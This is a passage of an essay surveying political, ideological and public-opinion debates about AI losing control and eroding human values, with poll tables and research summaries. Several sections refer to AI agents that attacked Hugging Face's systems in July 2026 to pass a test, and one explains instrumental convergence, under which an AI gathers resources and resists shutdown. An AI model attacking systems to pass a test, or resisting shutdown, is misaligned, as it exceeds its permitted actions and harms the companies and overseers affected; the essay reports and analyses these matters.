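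Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. His vice-president, JD Vance, suggested an answer by calling the companies' proposals a "Trojan horse" for regulatory capture, in which companies obtain rules that favour them. Gil Luria, an analyst who spoke to Roytburg, thinks regulation can only benefit the large labs, because they can afford the safety teams and lawyers it requires. If so, Trump is wrong that it would ruin them. Vance's suspicion is the more serious objection, and critics on the left share it.

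People who describe AI as a race with China have a real concern, since an American slowdown might let China catch up. Amodei told CBS News that this was the "toughest dilemma" in his own plan, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. But winning the race would not make the winner's AI controllable. Chen (2026) argues in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the shared risks would remain after one country won (*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a company in the United States, which Trump says is winning the race.

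His administration has also acted as though some of the dangers were real. In June, according to RedState, it blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models on national-security grounds. The same month, Trump ordered security agencies to develop tests of what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. These measures address misuse and foreign rivals more than AI that escapes control, so they don't strictly contradict his posts, but they are odd precautions to take if the president is the only guardrail AI needs.

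The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that Trump has spent millions of dollars on shares in companies with AI projects, including Nvidia and Microsoft. These investments are a reason to examine his claims closely, just as Anthropic's share sale was a reason to examine Amodei's, but neither man's financial interest shows that he is wrong.

### Human control with a right to develop

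The Chinese government accepts the need for control and objects to being excluded. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He also opposed "overstretching" the idea of national security and putting one country's security above others', and offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years. China had already asserted in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI.

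Trump described China's position very differently. The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026) quotes his claim that Xi had just announced China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". This claim is hard to reconcile with the July speech, although Xi did not propose slowing down. He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability.

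Xi said that humanity's common values should shape AI, and that it should not erode the diversity of civilisations or the uniqueness of national cultures. The values he sees at risk are mainly those of nations, whereas Leo worries about each person's values.

After Amodei's essay, the Global Times accused him of following a "Cold War playbook". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. The Global Times replied that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI worldwide. It may be right that Chinese companies cut off from foreign research would repeat mistakes others had already made, but cooperating with them could also help them build dangerous systems sooner.

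Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, attributes the Cold War phrase to Xi, but it came from the newspaper's editorial. A state newspaper can be harsher than a president who may have to negotiate. Alberto compares worried companies and unworried governments to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, and President Harry Truman. The comparison fits Trump better than Xi, who at least names control as a goal.

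ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) notes that Beijing answers criticism of its military spending in much the same way, by saying that China threatens nobody and that Washington wants to hold it back. A more basic criticism is that AI that obeyed the Chinese Communist Party would be under human control even if ordinary citizens had no say over it. China's 2023 rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so the government decides which values AI may express in China even as it speaks of cultural diversity abroad.

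### Corporate power

Critics on the left focus on who owns AI. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made an early version of this argument in BuzzFeed News in December 2017. He observed that the imagined superintelligence, which pursues one goal and ignores the damage, behaves much like a technology company pursuing growth. He suggested that Silicon Valley's executives feared such a machine because they could not imagine one that acted differently from their own companies.

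*The silent bomb*, published in the socialist journal Links after Amodei's essay, connects both the loss of control and the loss of human values to competition for profit. It calls loss of control the tip of the iceberg and sees a graver danger in AI companies using recommendation algorithms to shape what billions of people think, while selling them tools that do their thinking for them. It reads Amodei's essay as an admission that companies can't stop on their own, and expects any safety measures they adopt to be mostly for show.

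In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders published a report on AI and jobs that proposed remedies including a tax on companies that replace workers with machines and a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. These were more limited than the bill to outlaw superintelligence, which he later joined. They would spread the gains from AI and give workers some leverage, but would leave the companies in charge of the technology.

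This frame explains the companies' behaviour well, since the race model also explains it by incentives, without assuming that anyone is ignorant of the danger. But public ownership would not end a race between states. The Soviet Union had no private arms companies, yet it built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and ran a huge secret biological weapons programme. The evidence about the mind is also weaker than the journal suggests. It relies partly on the MIT essay study, whose small sample cannot show lasting harm. The journal also gives little proof that algorithms systematically favour a capitalist outlook, and an algorithm built to hold attention will promote an attack on capitalism too if enough people watch it.

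### Opposition to transhumanism

Part of the American right fears the same companies for a different reason. Senator Josh Hawley told the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025 that the AI revolution was proceeding along transhumanist lines. He thought the ambition to overcome human limits showed an elite's contempt for ordinary workers and for the worth of each person. He wanted people to be able to sue AI companies, and argued that only humans should drive cars and trucks.

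Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, has campaigned against transhumanism for years on his programme *War Room*, which has a transhumanism editor. In October 2025 he signed the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. By September 2026 *Fortune* was describing him and Sanders as allies against AI, with Trump on the other side. Bannon and Sanders agree that it is dangerous for a few very rich men to decide everyone's future, but they agree on little else. Sanders wants workers to share in the gains from automation, while Bannon and Hawley also want to protect an idea of what a human being is.

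This frame is mostly about values, though a ban on superintelligence would also address control. Its weakness is that it uses one label for several problems. Some AI developers hope to merge people with machines or hand the future to AI, and Hawley has good reason to ask them whether anyone else agreed to this. But a driverless lorry threatens a driver's job without changing what a human being is. People also accept many devices that overcome bodily limits, such as pacemakers and cochlear implants, so opponents of transhumanism need to explain which changes degrade people and which help them.

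### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

In his 2023 Scientific American essay *AI Is an Existential Threat*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits argued that the threat was existential only in the philosophical sense. People might get worse at making judgements as algorithms made more of them, and recommendation systems might leave them fewer chance discoveries. Chatbots might also deprive teachers of the written assignments that train students to think. He thought humanity would survive but live a poorer life, and that fantastic worries about a cataclysm obscured these subtler harms.

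Other critics say the worry distracts from more immediate harms. In March 2023 the AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticised the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. They wrote that it focused on hypothetical risks and ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent and the growing concentration of power. They also objected to describing AI as an independent force, because this draws attention away from the companies that build it. Before Britain's AI safety summit that November, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, complained that it had left out the people most affected by AI.

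Those who emphasize present harms argue that ministers and legislators have limited time, and that meetings about runaway superintelligence leave less of it for problems such as a hiring program that rejects disabled applicants. Present harms already have victims, who can often prove what happened to them. Companies may also prefer to discuss a future disaster, which costs them nothing today, rather than a lawsuit over something they have already done.

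Defenders of the extinction frame answer that some harms cannot be repaired, so society has to act before there are victims. Governments can also work on two problems at once. The 1963 treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests responded to fallout that was already contaminating milk, and was also a first step in restraining the arms race. The EU's AI Act regulates hiring and credit systems as well as frontier models. Independent audits and a duty to report incidents could help both rejected job applicants and the next company in Hugging Face's position.

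The available experiments favour this reply. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2025 that reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about immediate harms. But the experiments measured the opinions of ordinary readers, who do not have to allocate budgets or parliamentary time, so they don't show whether governments get distracted. Testing that would require records of how governments spent their time and money before and after the warnings became prominent.

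The division between present and future harm has also become less clear. Eisikovits wrote that AI was far from being able to choose the intermediate goals it would need to cause serious damage. But in July 2026, AI agents chose to attack a company's systems as a step towards passing a test. That part of his essay now looks wrong, though his argument about judgement didn't depend on it. People who dismissed loss of control as science fiction in 2023 may themselves have drawn attention away from a harm that occurred three years later.

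### Where do optimists and pessimists part?

Public arguments about AI often sound like conflicts over values. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) looked for exactly where opposing arguments diverge. They used interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running American programme whose guests include many researchers and executives. The first version, from December 2025, covered risks to human existence and jobs. A revised version adds risks to human relationships and uses 493 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

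Truong and colleagues used AI models to summarise each guest's remarks about AI and break them into chains of reasoning. Each chain goes from premises, which can be facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or value judgements, to a conclusion. Two models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, extracted the chains separately, and an OpenAI model compared the results with the source and made the final decision. The models also filled in unstated premises, assuming that the speaker was trying to be coherent. For example, a guest who says AI is dangerous because it will outpace regulation probably assumes that unregulated AI would do harm.

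The researchers then paired every optimistic chain with every pessimistic one on the same subject, except when both came from the same person. For each pair that disagreed, they used the models to find premises that could not both be true and to identify the "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled the others. If speakers disagreed about every type of premise equally, a type that made up 30 per cent of their premises would also make up about 30 per cent of the roots. The table gives the actual share of roots, with this expected share in brackets.

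| Type of premise | Human existence | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Values | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

Optimists and pessimists about human survival differ mainly over whether designers can anticipate what AI will do. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, is an optimist who expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and thinks many good AI systems could counter the bad ones. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, thinks that controlling a superintelligence is effectively impossible and that people would get no second chance. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. On jobs, guests disagree mostly about whether AI will create new work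 as earlier machines did.

Disagreements about relationships were more often about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her results but thought real human contact was preferable. More studies of loneliness would not settle their disagreement, because it is about what a good relationship is. Only about a quarter of the pairs on this subject reached directly incompatible conclusions, compared with 82 per cent on human existence. However, the debate supplied only 65 conclusions, so the larger share of value disagreements could be due to chance.

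If the pattern holds, the fear of losing control and the fear of losing human values need different kinds of argument. Experiments and incidents can change people's minds about whether AI will escape control. They can also show whether AI reduces loneliness or skill, but not how much human company or effort people should accept losing in exchange for its benefits.

The method may understate conflicts over values. Two reviewers checked 200 chains and had no reservations about 196, but that shows only that the extraction was faithful. Models had to infer 42.5 per cent of the value premises because speakers left them unstated. Two guests might also agree that extinction would be terrible but disagree about whether a 2 per cent risk of it is worth taking for a cure for cancer. A question about extinction alone would miss that difference in values. However, Truong and colleagues point to a separate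 project in which opposing experts argued for months and also found that they disagreed more about forecasts and causes than about morals.

Podcast guests can explain their reasoning for hours, while a politician's post may only state a conclusion and name an enemy. Truong and colleagues worry that disagreements about forecasts could become conflicts of identity, which evidence would do less to resolve. Trump's posts show how that could happen. A supporter who accepts that warnings about AI belong in the same category as the Russia investigation has a reason to reject the next warning before hearing what happened.

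## How many people share the worry, and what shifts their views?

Pollsters, mostly in the United States, have asked the public about both losing control of AI and losing human values. More Americans seem to worry about what AI will do to people's abilities than about machines escaping control.

### Which fear is more common?

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam et al., 2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 for the non-partisan Pew Research Center. It asked the 57 per cent who rated AI's risks to society as high to give the main reason in their own words. Of this group, 27 per cent said AI would erode human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think critically. This was the most common reason. Another 18 per cent mentioned misinformation, 17 per cent mentioned people's ability to control AI, and 11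 per cent mentioned crime and other malicious uses.

That works out at about 15 per cent of all adults for the first reason and 10 per cent for control. Both figures are minimums, because someone who wrote only about fake videos may have other worries too. The "control" category was also broad, and included complaints that were as much about lawmakers as about AI. One man in his sixties wrote that society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI".

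Many more people expected harm when Pew asked about specific abilities. Of those surveyed, 53 per cent thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16 per cent thought it would make them better. Half thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5 per cent thought better. Opinion was more divided on solving problems, with 38 per cent expecting people to get worse and 29 per cent expecting them to get better.

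In the same survey, 61 per cent wanted more control over the use of AI in their own lives, up from 55 per cent in 2024. This is not quite the same as fearing a loss of control of AI, since someone may want to switch off the AI summaries in a search engine without worrying that an agent will escape from a laboratory.

Pew did this survey a year before the attack on Hugging Face. In October 2026, ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about both halves of the fear. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 62 per cent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. Extinction is the most extreme result of losing control, so the comparison probably understates the fear of losing control. The most common worry,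 at 73 per cent, was AI hacking secure computer systems, which could mean a criminal using AI or an agent acting by itself.

The two groups probably overlap, because Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of each. They might not, though, since 62 and 33 add up to less than 100, and a person can have one fear without the other. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), an Associated Press report on the October poll it ran with the research organisation NORC, quotes a 62-year-old woman in Albuquerque who said the speed of AI's development "doesn't really bother me", though she thinks AI could make people lazy and cause them to lose personal connections.

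Even people who fear AI as a weapon or an enemy tend to worry more about humans misusing it than about AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about autonomous agents doing so.

### What do people expect AI to do to human qualities?

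Elon University in North Carolina has asked about these qualities in the most detail. In July 2025 its Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) asked 1,005 American adults how AI would change twelve human traits by 2035. *Experts' views on being human in 2035* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2025) gives experts' answers to the same question from about six months earlier. The table gives the percentages who expected mostly positive and mostly negative change. The rest expected an even mixture or little change, or did not know.

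| Trait | Experts: positive / negative | Public: positive / negative |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 42 / 29 | 24 / 38 |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 40 / 30 | 16 / 48 |
| Innovative thinking and creativity | 39 / 30 | 17 / 45 |
| Ability to act independently | 29 / 44 | 11 / 49 |
| Thinking about one's own thinking | 27 / 36 | 10 / 53 |
| Thinking deeply about complex ideas | 21 / 50 | 14 / 53 |
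| Identity, meaning and purpose | 18 / 39 | 9 / 42 |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | 16 / 48 | 17 / 43 |
| Mental well-being | 14 / 45 | 12 / 42 |
| Social and emotional intelligence | 14 / 50 | 9 / 55 |
| Empathy and moral judgement | 12 / 45 | 8 / 49 |
| Trust in shared values and norms | 10 / 48 | 9 / 41 |

The public expected more harm than good for all twelve traits. The experts agreed about nine of them but thought curiosity, decision-making and creativity would improve. Those three cover much of what leads people to make discoveries, so the two groups disagree about the fear itself, and each side can cite experiments on learning and effort. Few people in either group were optimistic about empathy and moral judgement.

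The experts' percentages warrant more caution than the public's. The Imagining the Digital Future Center drew its public respondents from a random sample, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. It did not choose the experts at random, and its report, *Being Human in 2035*, calls the exercise a "nonscientific canvassing". The 301 experts in the table are those who chose to answer, so nobody can tell how well they represent other experts. The Center also writes that "most" of them expected mainly negative change in the nine other areas, but no more than half gave that answer in any of the nine.

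The answers about individual traits are also more negative than the public's answer to a general question about how AI would change "the essence of being human". On that question, 41 per cent expected about equal amounts of good and bad, 25 per cent mostly bad and 9 per cent mostly good.

People with more education were more likely to expect harm to these traits, which surprised the Center, because educated people usually welcome new technology more than others do. Pew's figures suggest that they may expect both more risk and more benefit from AI. Among people with postgraduate degrees, 61 per cent rated its risks as high and 33 per cent rated its benefits as high, compared with 51 and 20 per cent among people with no more than a high school education.

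### Has the worry grown?

Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the latest results, from June 2026.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
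| Under 30 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Nearly all the increase among all adults came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as people became familiar with ChatGPT, which was released shortly before the 2022 survey. The overall figure has barely changed since then, but young adults have become as likely to worry as older adults.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2026.

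Worry about jobs is a likely reason for the change among young people. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent in two years. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. The fear of losing a job may make people more likely to believe the other warnings, although pessimism about AI could equally well cause the fear about jobs.

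The main measures of public worry about AI barely changed between early 2026 and the autumn, even though the agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown in September. The news reached most of the public. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in the Straits Times, reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 69 per cent had followed news of the companies' calls to slow down. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that in March 55 per cent of Quinnipiac's sample expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. In September it was 53 per cent. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February that 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 per cent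 thought so.

This may be because the questions were too general to detect a change. An attack on a software company's servers does not alter most people's daily lives, and someone who already thought AI was moving too fast could only repeat that answer. The Reuters/Ipsos poll did find that the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, but with 1,277 people in the September sample, a rise that small could be chance.

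The parties may have moved apart, though. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was moving too quickly. By October, after Trump had called the danger a hoax, the Los Angeles Times article put the figures at about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. These figures come from different pollsters, so they do not establish a trend, and CBS News found little connection between party and opinion in a poll taken a few days after Trump's post. But a gap that widens from 5 points to about 25 is what one would expect if some Republicans were following Trump.

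The parties are not yet divided on every question. Most people in both parties told the Associated Press and NORC that the government should keep AI under human control, and 54 per cent of Republicans in the ABC poll thought the government was doing too little to regulate it.

### How much depends on the question?

The share of Americans who think AI is harmful ranges from about four in ten to nearly six in ten, depending on the poll. Much of the difference comes from whether the pollster offered a middle answer.

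| Poll | What it asked | Middle answer | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2026 | Does AI do more harm or more good? | Equal amounts: 52% | 39% | 9% |
| Pew, February 2026 | How will AI affect society over 20 years? | Equally positive and negative: 31% | 40% | 16% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Will AI do more harm or more good in your daily life? | None reported | 53% | 34% |
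| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Is AI good or bad for society? | None reported | 57% | 42% |

Without a middle answer, people with mixed feelings have to pick a side, and many who lean only slightly towards "good" count as supporters. The positive share rises from 9 to 42 per cent, an even larger change than in the negative share.

Poll results on extinction vary just as much. Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks later, only 33 per cent told ABC and its partners that there was a high risk of extinction. Quinnipiac's figure combines the 38 per cent who were "very concerned" with the 35 per cent who were "somewhat concerned", and a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think is unlikely. The 38 per cent is much closer to ABC's result.

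Similarly, many people who accept a pause on AI when a pollster proposes it evidently prefer something milder when that is also an option. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, reported that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. A year later, Quinnipiac gave people four choices about the pace of development. Only 30 per cent chose to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47 per cent chose to slow down.

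Polls find the most agreement with statements that people have little reason to reject. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, found that 86 per cent of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and this one mentioned no drawback. Questions that include a drawback are a fairer test, and support for safety is high on those too. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. When Reuters and Ipsos made people choose, 73 per cent thought safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 per cent thought the opposite.

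Most people in the CBS poll wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. They could have both only if China slowed down too, which is roughly what Amodei is asking for.

### Is the worry mainly American?

Americans are among the most worried people pollsters have surveyed. When Pew asked its question about concern and excitement in 25 countries in 2025, a median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at about 50 per cent, and lowest in South Korea, at 16 per cent.

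China was not among the 25. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos interviews people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. Respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. More importantly, the survey doesn't measure how many people in China fear losing control of AI, since a person can like AI products and still have that fear.

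In November 2026 the pollster Russian Field and the website Naked Science asked 1,800 Russian adults whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Fifty-nine per cent thought them justified (18 per cent definitely and 41 per cent mostly), while 31 per cent thought them exaggerated. The share who thought them justified rose steadily with age, from 49 per cent of people under 30 to 68 per cent of those over 60. In the United States, by contrast, people under 30 were more likely than people over 60 to think AI was developing too fast. Being young or using AI a lot does not seem enough to explain young Americans' wariness.

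### What do AI researchers think?

For years the standard source was a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. It was answered by 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The researchers asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5 per cent.

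Wording also affected the researchers' answers. Some of them, chosen at random, were asked a narrower question about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10 per cent, which was higher than the median for the broader question. The two medians cannot both be right, because a catastrophe caused by loss of control is only one kind of catastrophe caused by AI. Mentioning the cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The answers show that many of the researchers took the danger seriously, but they don't measure the danger itself. They also date from before AI agents could do much, so they are now mostly of historical interest.

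Newer studies are smaller and look more closely at people's reasons. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who split between seeing AI as a tool people could control and seeing it as an agent they might not be able to control. Of those surveyed, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that many goals give an AI reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Perhaps learning the arguments makes people worry, or people who already worry are more likely to read them.

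Field and others interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewers chose whom to approach, so this does not show that 80 per cent of the field agrees. The 1,171 employees who signed the pacing statement in July 2026 are a much larger group, but a petition includes only people who agree with it.

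American AI experts are more positive about AI than the public, but about as likely to want more control over its use in their own lives. In a 2024 Pew survey of more than 1,000 experts, 47 per cent were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11 per cent of the public. Among the experts, 57 per cent wanted more control, compared with 55 per cent of the public.

### Does reading about extinction crowd out other worries?

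In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested critics' claim that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then rated their concern about various risks.

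Headlines about AI catastrophe raised people's concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. This suggests that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two. In every group, people worried much more about the immediate harms.

Participants read only a few headlines and answered soon afterwards, so the experiments can't show what months of coverage would do, or whether newspapers that print more about extinction print less about biased hiring software. But the results count against the simplest version of the critics' claim. They also show that framing can change opinion a little, which makes it more striking that a summer of alarming news left the general polls almost unchanged.

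### Why do worried people keep using AI?

AI use has grown quickly among people who say they distrust it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 per cent of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 per cent in 2024. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* puts personal use of AI at 68 per cent, up from 45 per cent in late 2024. The Rutgers figure may be higher partly because "AI" covers more than chatbots.

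People who use AI more tend to fear it less. In Pew's 2025 survey, 42 per cent of those who interacted with AI several times a day were more concerned than excited, compared with 62 per cent of those who did so less than several times a week. But only 16 per cent of the frequent users were more excited than concerned. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports a similar pattern in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, where 46 per cent of weekly users and 55 per cent of people who never used AI feared it would harm politics. Using AI may make people less afraid of it, or people who fear AI may avoid using it.

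Some people may worry about AI and still use it because they think the harm happens to others. When Gottfried and colleagues asked whether chatbots had affected respondents' own creativity, about 43 per cent of chatbot users said they had helped and 22 per cent said they had hurt. Americans' predictions for people in general were almost the reverse, with 53 per cent expecting creative thinking to get worse. Some chatbot users may misjudge the effect on themselves, since people might not notice their own creativity fading. Or they may be right about themselves and too pessimistic about everyone else.

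Another explanation is that people are content to use AI as long as a person is in charge. If AI had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81 per cent of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll in March would still want both to read theirs, and 3 per cent would rely on the AI alone. In the Rutgers survey, 34 per cent would let AI assist with hiring decisions but not make the final choice.

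Nearly a third of the employed adults in the Rutgers survey said their job required them to use AI. Their use of it is therefore almost no evidence of whether they think the technology is under control or good for them.
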